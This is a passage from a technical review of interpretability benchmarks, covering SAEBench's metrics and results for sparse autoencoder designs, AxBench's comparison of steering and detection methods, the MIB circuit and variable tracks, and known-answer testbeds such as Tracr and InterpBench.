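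The general latent still looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it now has exceptions. Karvonen and colleagues describe such latents as firing on 95% of the right words and missing an arbitrary 5%. Someone who looked only at the examples on which a latent fires would not see the gaps. A latent for deception could have the same problem, which would matter a great deal to anyone using it as an alarm.

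SAEBench measures absorption with first letters, because the right answers are beyond dispute. For each letter, it trains a probe on the model's activations and treats the probe's direction as the model's own representation of the letter. It then looks for the main latents for that letter. The best single latent always counts, and more are added only while each one improves the classification by a set amount. For every test word that the probe gets right, the metric works out how much of the letter's direction comes from the main latents and how much from other latents:

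absorption = contribution of other latents / (contribution of other latents + contribution of main latents)

A latent's contribution is its value multiplied by the overlap between its direction and the probe's. If the main latents contribute 2 for the word "short" and the "short" latent contributes 6, absorption is 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. Absorption is zero for words where the main latents account for all of the letter's direction. SAEBench averages absorption over all the words and subtracts the average from 1, so a higher score is better.

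The trial version of the benchmark counted another latent only if it supplied at least 40% of the letter's direction. The published version has no such minimum, because Karvonen and colleagues had seen many cases in which several latents each supplied part of the direction. The looser rule includes these cases but may also count latents whose directions overlap slightly with the probe's by chance.

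### Editing facts and removing knowledge

SAEBench's version of RAVEL covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the field, gender and country of birth of Nobel laureates. As in Chaudhary and Geiger's test, a trained mask selects which latents' values to copy from, say, Tokyo to Paris. Half of the mask's 7,000 training examples train it to change the target attribute, and the other half train it to leave the other attributes unchanged. For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues combined a mask with MDAS, trained it for five times as many passes through the data, and reached 0.87.

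The unlearning test checks whether an SAE can be used to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model. It selects latents that fire often on specialist biology texts but on very few Wikipedia tokens. A latent for viruses might qualify, but one for scientific writing in general would probably fire too often on Wikipedia. Whenever a selected latent fires, the test sets it to a large negative value. The model should then fail multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology but still correctly answer questions about history, geography, computer science and ageing.

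The test tries 16 combinations of settings and reports the one with the lowest accuracy on biology among those that keep accuracy on the other subjects above 99%. The score therefore shows what an SAE can do with well-chosen settings, and someone who had to fix the settings in advance might get a worse result.

### Deleting latents: SCR and TPP

Karvonen and colleagues designed the last two metrics because pushing hard on a few latents can change a model's behaviour even if other latents also carry the concept. Setting latents to zero is a stricter test, since the concept disappears only if every latent that carries it is set to zero.

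For SCR, suppose a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. It will pick up gender as well as profession. On a balanced set of biographies, with male nurses and female professors too, it might be right only 60% of the time. The test then deletes the latents most closely tied to gender and tries again. If the SAE has separate latents for gender and profession, the classifier loses the misleading cue and keeps the useful one, and its accuracy might rise to 80%. The score compares this improvement with the largest one possible:

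SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

Here A_base is the accuracy before the deletion, A_abl is the accuracy after it, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If A_oracle is 95%, the score is (0.80 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.57. SCR also uses Amazon reviews, where the classifier should recognise the product type and the misleading cue is whether the review is positive. The main results come from deleting 20 latents, few enough for a person to check by hand.

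TPP does not need a misleading cue. It trains one probe for each of several concepts, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker, and deletes the latents for one concept at a time:

TPP = average drop in accuracy for the targeted concept − average drop for the others

If deleting the attorney latents lowers the attorney probe's accuracy from 95% to 65% and the other probes' accuracy from 95% to 93%, the difference between the two drops is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, since it would make good scores negative.

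### Seven designs and over 200 SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues trained their own SAEs to compare seven designs on equal terms. The designs include one from Anthropic (ReLU), one from OpenAI (TopK) and two from Google DeepMind (Gated and JumpReLU).

| Design | How it keeps the description sparse |
|---|---|
| ReLU | penalises the sum of the latents' values |
| TopK | keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each token |
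| BatchTopK | keeps the largest latents across a batch, so some tokens get more than others |
| Gated | decides whether a latent is on separately from how large it is |
| JumpReLU | sets a latent to zero unless it passes a threshold learned for that latent |
| P-anneal | shifts the penalty during training towards a simple count of active latents |
| Matryoshka | works like BatchTopK, but nested subsets of latents must also reconstruct the activation |

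The Matryoshka design discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest subset contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. When that subset has to reconstruct an activation for "short" on its own, the "short" latent is unavailable, so the "starts with S" latent has to fire.

SAEBench trained each design on one middle layer in each of two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target levels of sparsity. That makes 252 combinations, all trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. L0 ranged from 20 to about 1,000, while researchers normally use values between 20 and 200.

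### The best reconstruction did not give the best SAE

The main results come from the widest SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. At L0 values between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sparse probing. However, in a post on the project's website, Karvonen and colleagues describe the probing result as only near the best. On absorption and SCR, Matryoshka led by 30% to 40%. But among the sparser SAEs, with an L0 below 100, it came only fifth of seven for reconstruction, so a researcher who looked only at that metric would have chosen BatchTopK.

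SAEBench's results are good evidence for using several metrics, since the ranking depends so much on what one measures. They are weaker evidence that Matryoshka SAEs are better overall. SCR and TPP are closely related, so Matryoshka's wins on them are not really independent, and Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, advises against using either. Without them, Matryoshka's remaining clear wins are on absorption and RAVEL. Its advantage also shrank in smaller dictionaries and often vanished at L0 values above 200. Karvonen and Neel Nanda, one of his co-authors on SAEBench, also helped write a paper on the Matryoshka design. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka was also the best design for probing in their artificial data, where they knew the right answers.

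TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU and P-anneal all beat the ReLU design on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, though wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the highest scores of all on probing with one latent. The five newer designs were often hard to tell apart on SAEBench's metrics. Their developers had concentrated on better reconstruction, but the differences in reconstruction among these designs brought little visible benefit on the other metrics.

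### Larger dictionaries were worse at separating concepts

Wider SAEs reconstructed activations better, and their latents were easier to describe. But absorption got worse with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. SCR scores also fell with width in most designs, but they generally rose in Matryoshka SAEs.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries score worse because of feature splitting, in which a general latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A single latent for gender might become separate latents for pronouns, titles and first names, so deleting 20 latents would remove less of the concept. Another possible explanation is that 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. The researchers tested this by deleting between 5 and 500 latents, and most designs still got worse with size. ReLU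 SAEs improved with size, but they started from the lowest scores of any design.

All the SAEs trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones may have been further from fully trained. But more training might not help with absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, increasing the training data from 5 million to 50 million tokens raised loss recovered from 0.972 to 0.977 in one set of SAEs, but lowered the absorption score from 0.892 to 0.809. These SAEs were unusually dense, with an L0 of around 2,000.

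Karvonen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents and were trained for much longer. Reconstruction and automated interpretation improved with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse, so the problem isn't limited to the benchmark's own SAEs. This also gives outsiders a reason to doubt that the huge dictionaries OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2024 were better at representing concepts without splitting them across latents. But that conclusion requires extrapolating a long way, from small open models to much larger closed ones.

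### No sparsity suits every task

A low L0 often made latents easier for people to understand, while a high L0 improved reconstruction and the scores on absorption, RAVEL and TPP. Scores on sparse probing and SCR were sometimes best at an intermediate L0. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise.

SAEs scored best on RAVEL and TPP at an L0 above 400, well outside the usual range. The researchers guess that this is because a very sparse SAE has to pack several concepts into each active latent. But SCR scores did not follow this pattern, although SCR is very similar to TPP, and the researchers have no good explanation for the difference. An effect of sparsity could easily be mistaken for a better design, so they advise developers to train a new kind of SAE at several levels of sparsity, alongside comparable older ones.

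Karvonen and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-1B whose weights were still random. Such a model has learned nothing, so a metric that detects learned concepts should give its SAEs much lower scores. Sparse probing and SCR did, but automated interpretation scores were only slightly lower. This suggests that a latent can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model has learned, perhaps because it responds to particular words. TPP scores were higher for the random model than for the trained one. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from that, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy.

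### The limits its authors acknowledge

Several of the metrics need concepts with reliable labels, such as professions, spelling and facts about cities. These concepts are a tiny part of what a language model represents, so the metrics test only a fraction of each SAE's latents, and some of the scores are noisy. No comparable labels exist for deception or power-seeking, which are among the most important concepts in labs' announcements. A good SAEBench score makes it somewhat more likely that an SAE handles such concepts well, but the benchmark doesn't test them directly.

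Karvonen and colleagues also say that the metrics may miss what researchers learn from studying latents by hand. Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the existing test sets for unlearning, so that metric relies on a single test set. The comparison of designs covers only two fairly small models, and Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear in the smaller one.

Simpler methods outperform SAEs on several of the tasks. Karvonen and colleagues kept these tasks so that the benchmark would cover diverse criteria. The SAE with the top score on one of these tasks may still be a poor choice for it.

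### What has changed since, and who uses it

A trial version of SAEBench appeared in December 2024. The full version followed in March 2025 with Matryoshka SAEs, a working RAVEL test and a reversal of an earlier result about ReLU SAEs. The paper came out that July at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Karvonen and colleagues put the scores in a public browser on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. Users can plot one metric against another for the benchmark's own SAEs and for Gemma Scope. The trial version's results are in a separate set.

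The main addition since publication is a second sparse probing test called sae-probes. PyPI's *SAE Bench*, the current software's download page, lists it beside the original eight metrics. The new test uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses the classifier's settings more carefully, by checking them on data held back from training. It is also available separately as PyPI's *SAE Probes Benchmark*, which can run ordinary probes on the model's raw activations too, so researchers can check whether an SAE's latents work better for the task than the activations they came from.

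Chanin calls SAEBench the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs. It was built to compare SAE designs, but researchers have also used it for other purposes. Gupte and colleagues used it to track changes in a model, and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) applies it to SAEs on models with some of their weights removed. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) repeats the original sparse probing test with three random seeds because the published results came from only one.

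Many of these users report only some of the metrics. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* gives results for seven of the eight, but *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* uses only sae-probes and RAVEL. *Shaped SAEs* (2026), which introduces a new design, uses the two probing tests and measures of reconstruction. There can be good reasons to omit metrics, such as expense or doubts about their reliability. But omitting them weakens the protection a standard set was supposed to give, because readers cannot tell whether a new design would have done badly on the missing tests.

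Google DeepMind did not report SAEBench scores when it evaluated Gemma Scope 2. But according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it adopted a version of Matryoshka training because of evidence that the method reduces feature absorption.

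## Judging a method against simpler ones: AxBench and MIB

An SAE design can rank first in SAEBench even if a much simpler technique would do the same job better. Some researchers think an interpretability method deserves credit only if it beats simpler alternatives at a task that somebody might want done.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that if an SAE's latents match the concepts the model uses, they should make some tasks easier, such as recognising a concept from a handful of examples. Researchers can measure this without an answer key. SAEs take a lot of compute to train, so even a tie with a classifier that needs almost none counts against them.

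The weak point is the assumption that an accurate method will also be useful. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even the model's true concepts might give a classifier only a mild advantage. A perfect SAE would then roughly tie with the baseline, and the test would wrongly count it as a failure. How much a defeat should count against SAEs therefore depends on how confident we are that the right concepts would have helped with the task. A win can also mislead, because a method such as prompting can control a model well without explaining anything about it.

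### Probing with and without SAEs

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, which sae-probes now uses. In one, the task is to predict whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, and in another, whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and took the activation at the last token. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, trained directly on these activations. The SAE probe was a logistic regression on latents from a Gemma Scope SAE. It used 16 or 128 latents instead of the one used in SAEBench's sparse probing test, but they were chosen the same way.

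With so many datasets and SAEs, some SAE probe is bound to beat the other methods on some dataset by luck. To guard against this, the researchers simulated a practitioner who tries several methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to new data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

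That result alone is weak evidence, since an ordinary classifier with enough data can find the concept by itself. So Kantamneni and colleagues made the task harder. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, flipped up to half of the labels, and tested on text that differed systematically from the training text. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement under any of these conditions.

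On the altered text they often did worse than logistic regression. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did much worse when the researchers translated the text into French, because it does not fire on the French phrase at all. Its automatic label, "mentions of living rooms", does not indicate this limitation.

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined a 2024 report by Anthropic researchers that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Anthropic's probes used the whole text by taking each latent's highest value across all the tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also let the baseline use the whole text by learning which tokens to attend to. Anthropic's baseline had instead taken the highest value of each entry of the activation,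 which works poorly. This may explain Anthropic's result, but Kantamneni and colleagues could not check because they did not have the single dataset it came from.

SAEs had one notable success, on a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A single latent fired on many sentences labelled grammatical, most of which turned out to be ungrammatical. Logistic regression also flagged such sentences, but when three large language models voted on the correct labels, the latent was considerably more accurate on the sentences that the dataset had mislabelled. This is only one dataset, and on the full set of corrected labels the two methods did about equally well.

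### How AxBench works

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) applied the same principle to steering as well as detection in *AxBench*. They tested two layers in each of two open-weight models, the instruction-following versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents. A language model had written these labels.

Each concept has 144 training examples. Half are responses to instructions that GPT-4o mini wrote to include the concept, and half are ordinary responses from the Gemma model. Generating the examples for one concept costs less than a cent. The detection test uses about 72 more examples, including some traps in which a related word has a different meaning. For a concept like river banks, a trap might be a passage about a bank that lends money.

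The detection metric is AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random passage with the concept than to a random one without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1.

For steering, the model responds to ordinary instructions while each method tries to bring in the concept. A language model then rates every response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contains the concept (*c*), whether it addresses the instruction (*i*) and whether it is fluent (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

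score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) includes real responses with their ratings. In one example, a model steered with a latent for alcohol was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir", then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score, the harmonic mean, is 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. When steered with a latent for China and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, the model gave a guide to Beijing. The judge gave this response 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction because it ignored the question, and 1 for fluency. An ordinary average would be 1, but the harmonic mean is 0 because one of the ratings is 0.

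Stronger steering usually makes the concept more prominent, at least up to a point, but makes the response less relevant. Wu and colleagues therefore tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and reported its score on five others.

### What AxBench found

The table shows averages over the four layers. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, trains a single direction to detect and steer at the same time. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights.

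| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

In detection, the SAE's poor score seems to come mostly from bad labels. If a label misdescribes its latent, the latent is tested on a concept it doesn't represent. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the training examples to pick the best latent for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap to difference-in-means.

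The detection test is also rather easy. A classifier that only counts words, with no access to the model's activations, scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues included it because text written by a language model tends to have telltale patterns. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that a method reads a model's internals well, but scoring below a word counter is still a poor result for the SAE used without labelled data.

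Choosing latents with the training examples did not improve steering, and the score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Linear probes show the same split, with nearly the best detection and some of the worst steering, so a direction that works for detecting a concept evidently does not always work for steering.

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had reported that steering Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model, with SAE latents often worked where difference-in-means failed. In AxBench, difference-in-means did somewhat better than the SAE, winning on 58.7% of concepts with ties counted as half. This weakens the general claim that latents steer better, but it doesn't refute what Anthropic saw in Claude, where the researchers chose the latents by hand and had only a few examples for each difference-in-means direction. Both methods scored badly in AxBench, and the gap between them was small compared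 with how far both fell below prompting.

Whether to compare SAEs with prompting depends on the purpose of the comparison. Jørgensen and Hansen call prompting a baseline that can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. It is still a fair baseline if the goal is to make a chatbot talk about baseball, and the SAE loses to it. But prompting is the wrong baseline for judging whether an SAE has found the model's representation of baseball, because prompting doesn't locate any representation. Difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 are better baselines for that purpose because they also produce a direction inside the model.

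### Choosing better latents

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be partly to blame, because Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Several researchers have since tried to show that SAEs steer well if one picks the right latents.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish latents that respond to the input from latents that affect the output. They project a latent's direction onto the model's vocabulary and list the 20 tokens it promotes most strongly. For the input score, they take the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly and calculate the share that appear in this list. For the output score, they set the latent to a high value while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and measure how far the most favoured token on the list rises in the model's predictions.

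Few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. One latent in Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Steering with it had no useful effect before the model broke down and kept repeating "school". Another latent, with an output score of 0.81, made the model write fluently about a girl whose hair was a mess. Latents like the first are common in early layers, and latents like the second are common in late layers. Labels usually describe the text on which a latent fires, so they are a poor guide to what steering with it will make the model write.

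The researchers then reran AxBench on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported it | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as AxBench reported it | 0.602 | 0.580 |
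| Prompting, as AxBench reported it | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as an improvement of two to three times, but much of it appeared before they applied the filter. Their rerun used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and possibly different instructions. It also averaged each rating over the five test instructions before taking the harmonic mean, which can only raise the score or leave it the same. Suppose one response gets 2, 0 and 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Each has a harmonic mean of 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2.

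In the rerun, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. These gains should be interpreted cautiously because the filter drops concepts whose latents look weak rather than finding better latents for them. The filtered average covers only the remaining concepts, whereas the scores for ReFT-r1 and LoRA cover all 500. In a separate sample across all layers, a threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60% of latents. The result is good evidence that some latents steer much better than others and that a test that takes little compute can find them, but weaker evidence that SAEs as a whole rival supervised methods.

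Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels instead. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users tag their posts by topic, and looked for latents that fired often in posts with a given tag but rarely in others. They dropped uncommon tags and latents with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. They then chose the best steering strength for each match.

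On several of the websites, the selected latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Latents with randomly sampled Neuronpedia labels scored about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported, which supports the idea that labels were a large part of the problem. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference.

The match with LoRA is less impressive than it sounds because Jørgensen and Hansen reused LoRA's AxBench score, which came from different and often more awkward concepts, instead of training LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags, so LoRA might have too. They also kept only the best matches, and they could not get the approach to steer Llama-3.1-8B well. However, some of the remaining shortfall may be due to errors by the judge. For example, when a latent for Spain made the model write a code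 comment in Spanish, the judge gave it 0 for the concept.

More recent work studies how to choose latents for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering towards it, and that it helps to include related latents into which a concept has split. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that they could partly predict how hard a latent would be to steer from how crowded its direction is by others in the dictionary, and that this didn't require running the model. On Qwen3-8B, though, crowding predicted only whether a latent would respond at all.

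Sparse methods can also score highest under AxBench's scoring system. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) used it to compare ways of steering a model towards six types of educational task, and the sparse method came first on five. Some margins were tiny, such as 1.399 against 1.389, and the paper used its own tasks rather than AxBench's 500 concepts.

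### Does supervision give up the SAE's main advantage?

Jørgensen and Hansen's method loses part of the SAE's main attraction, that nobody has to name a concept in advance. The SAE still learns its dictionary without labels, but the search can only identify concepts that already have a tag. Choosing latents with AxBench's training examples has the same limitation.

Anyone who has such examples can also compute a difference-in-means direction from them in moments. AxBench suggests that this direction will detect the concept at least as well as the best latent. It is unknown whether it would steer as well as Jørgensen and Hansen's selected latents, because they did not try it on their tags. The case for training an SAE therefore looks weak for concepts that people can name and illustrate. These include some of the concepts in labs' announcements, such as deception, although good examples of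 deception are harder to produce than those of baseball.

Arad and colleagues' output score avoids the problem because it needs no examples of the concept. A researcher can use it to find which latents are worth trying and which words they promote, even if nobody was looking for them.

Wu and colleagues reply that supervised methods can also handle many concepts. They released training data and directions for 16,000 concepts, and point out that adding another does not require retraining the rest. But those concepts, like the 500 in the main test, came from Gemma Scope's labels, so the supervised methods started from a list made with the help of an SAE. AxBench measures how well a method handles a concept that has already been named, but not whether SAEs are a good way to come up with the list.

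### MIB and its two tracks

A fairer comparison would give SAEs and competing methods the same supervision. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), built by Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, does this in one of its two tracks. One track compares methods for finding which parts of a model carry out a task, and the other compares methods for finding where the model represents a particular variable.

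Both tracks use four tasks:

- **Indirect objects:** complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- **Arithmetic:** add or subtract numbers of up to two digits.
- **Colour questions:** choose the colour of an object from four options, when the prompt has already stated it.
- **Science questions:** answer multiple-choice questions from grade-school science.

Interpretability researchers had studied the first two heavily and the other two very little, so it is harder for a method to do well just because its developers tuned it on familiar problems. The variable track also includes RAVEL's questions about cities.

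The models are Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GPT-2 small and a fifth that Mueller and colleagues trained to solve the indirect-object task in a known way. Not every model appears in every task, mainly because some models cannot do all of the tasks.

### Finding circuits

A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads, and the connections between them that together perform a task. To test a proposed circuit, researchers run the model on one prompt but replace the activations outside the circuit with those from a counterfactual prompt, which has a different answer. If the circuit performs the task, the model should still assign the original answer a higher probability than the counterfactual one.

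Let m be the strength of that preference, measured as the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. If m is 4 for the whole model, −4 with everything replaced and 2 for the circuit, then f is 6/8, or 0.75.

A large circuit has an unfair advantage, because it is easy to preserve the model's behaviour by keeping most of the model. MIB therefore measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. If k is the fraction of connections in the circuit,

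CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards methods that find the components that help with the task, while the circuit–model distance (CMD) rewards methods whose circuits behave like the whole model, including its flaws. A method can do well on CPR but worse on CMD because models often contain components that work against the right answer, and leaving them out can make a circuit favor that answer more strongly than the whole model does. If f were 1.5 at every circuit size, CPR would be 1.5, which is excellent, but CMD would be 0.5, where 0 is perfect.

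The direct way to find a circuit is to replace one connection at a time and see what changes, but this is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all connections at once from gradients, which describe how the output responds to small internal changes. A refined version that repeats the estimate at several points between the two prompts did best overall. On the indirect-object task, its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 in the four ordinary models, while random circuits scored around 0.7.

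The estimate, which takes less compute, did much better than the slow, exact method in Qwen-2.5, with a CMD of 0.02 against 0.49. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the exact method did worse because they only had enough compute to run it on fewer examples, and because testing connections one at a time can miss what happens when many change together. Information flow routes, a method that uses similarity between activations and makes no interventions, scored worse than random circuits on the indirect-object task in Gemma 2 and Llama.

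### SAE latents against plain neurons

The variable track uses the same kind of swap as RAVEL, but the variables can be steps in a calculation. For example, a person adding 17 and 25 on paper adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1, for a total of 42. Adding 30 and 47 requires no carrying. If a method has found where the model stores the carried digit, copying that value from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer.

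For plain neurons, PCA and SAEs, Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to select which units to swap. The masks learned from the same data with the same objective, so the comparison isolates the choice of units. The SAEs were ready-made ones from Gemma Scope and a similar collection for Llama. DAS, which learns its own directions from interventions, serves as a ceiling. These are the averages over layers for Llama-3.1-8B:

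| Variable | DAS | Neurons | PCA | SAE | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, colour questions | 77 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 46 |
| Letter of the answer, colour questions | 94 | 86 | 65 | 80 | 77 |
| Position of the answer, science questions | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| Letter of the answer, science questions | 88 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
| Carried digit | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |

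SAE latents did worse than neurons on all five variables. They also trailed by three or four points on RAVEL's continent, country and language. The *MIB* website lists one exception, continent in Gemma 2, where SAE latents led by one point at the best layer (72 against 71), but neurons were still ahead on average.

This is stronger evidence against SAEs than AxBench provides. Bad labels cannot explain the result, because the masks selected latents by their effect on the model's answers and ignored labels. A shortage of data is not a convincing explanation either. The colour questions have only 110 training examples, which might be too few to choose well among thousands of latents, but the science questions have over 2,000, and there the SAE fell further behind neurons in locating the answer's position.

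Defenders of SAEs can still object that researchers chose the variables in advance and that a model may not use them. No method did well on the carried digit, and Mueller and colleagues accept that these models may not have such a variable, in which case no choice of latents could have found it. The objection is weaker for the position of the answer, because DAS found directions for it and the SAE's latents captured them poorly.

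### The 2025 shared task

MIB's public leaderboards accept new methods, and the BlackboxNLP workshop used them for its 2025 competition. The organisers, Arad and colleagues, gave entrants training data, validation data and a public test set, but used a private test set for the final scores. For the indirect-object task, the private set contains names and objects that never appear in the public data. Entrants had to upload their circuits, or the code that converts activations into their chosen units, and the organisers' system scored them. These rules make it much harder to improve a score by tuning on the test set.

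Three teams entered the circuit track with eight methods, and the winner depended on the metric. Mondorf and colleagues did best on CPR by averaging the importance scores from four existing methods. They scored 2.43 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where MIB's strongest baseline, the slow, exact method, scored 2.30. Nikankin and colleagues got especially strong CMD scores by resampling the training data and discarding connections that seemed helpful in some samples and harmful in others. Two of the organisers, Arad and Belinkov, were also on this team, which is one more reason to value the private test set.

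The gains were uneven. On CMD, the baselines were already so close to zero in several tasks that there was little room to improve, and on the colour questions in Llama, Nikankin and colleagues' method scored 0.45, worse than a simple baseline's 0.09. Many cells in the results are empty because teams did not submit circuits for the larger models. The organisers also did not measure running time, so we cannot tell from the competition whether the better scores were worth the extra computation.

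In the variable track, the two non-linear extensions of DAS that did well on RAVEL's cities had a much smaller advantage elsewhere. On the colour questions in Llama, the more flexible version raised the score for the answer's position from 77 to 81 and for its letter from 94 to 95. On the carried digit, the simpler version scored 53, one point below DAS. Nobody entered a method that used SAEs, so the SAE scores in MIB are still the baselines that Mueller and colleagues obtained without an exhaustive search for the best settings. An SAE specialist might be able to improve on them.

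## Judging a method where the right answer is known

When every method scores badly on a real language model, as with the carried digit in MIB, the methods may have failed or the model may not contain what researchers were looking for. Some researchers therefore want to test a method first on a network or dataset they built themselves, so that they know its correct description. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) compare ordinary interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

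### Programs compiled into transformers

Tracr comes from Google DeepMind, but its code is public and outsiders have built on it. Tracr takes a short, readable program and sets a transformer's weights so that the transformer carries out the program, without training it.

One example program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input "x a c x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model has a residual stream with 14 entries. One layer writes a 1 into one entry wherever the token is x. A later layer averages that entry over the positions so far and writes the result into another entry. Researchers can check whether an interpretability method finds these two variables in the right places.

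Compiled models are easier to interpret than real models because each variable has its own part of the residual stream, so there is no superposition, and most of the weights are zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The fraction program still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. A compressed model for sorting numbers also got nearly every answer right, but it apparently stored each number's target position in a different format from the original program. The program was therefore no longer an exact answer key for the model. The researchers advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method.

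### Training a model to contain a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench* to provide models with known circuits and more natural weights. The team came from outside the big labs, with members at the University of Buenos Aires and the non-profit FAR AI. They trained 86 small transformers, each to use a circuit chosen in advance. Of these circuits, 85 came from compiled programs, and the other is a simplified version of one that earlier researchers had proposed for the indirect-object task.

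The training relies on interchange interventions, which RAVEL uses for testing. The researchers assign each variable in the program to a component of the transformer. They make the same swap in the program and the transformer, and train the transformer to give the program's answer. They also swap activations in components outside the circuit and penalise any change in the output. When they left out this step, components outside the circuit often affected the output.

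Gupta and colleagues then ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models. ACDC, which uses interventions to test which connections matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing. The two had differed little in an earlier comparison on circuits that people had mostly worked out by hand. A refined form of attribution patching did about as well as ACDC, but the plain form did badly.

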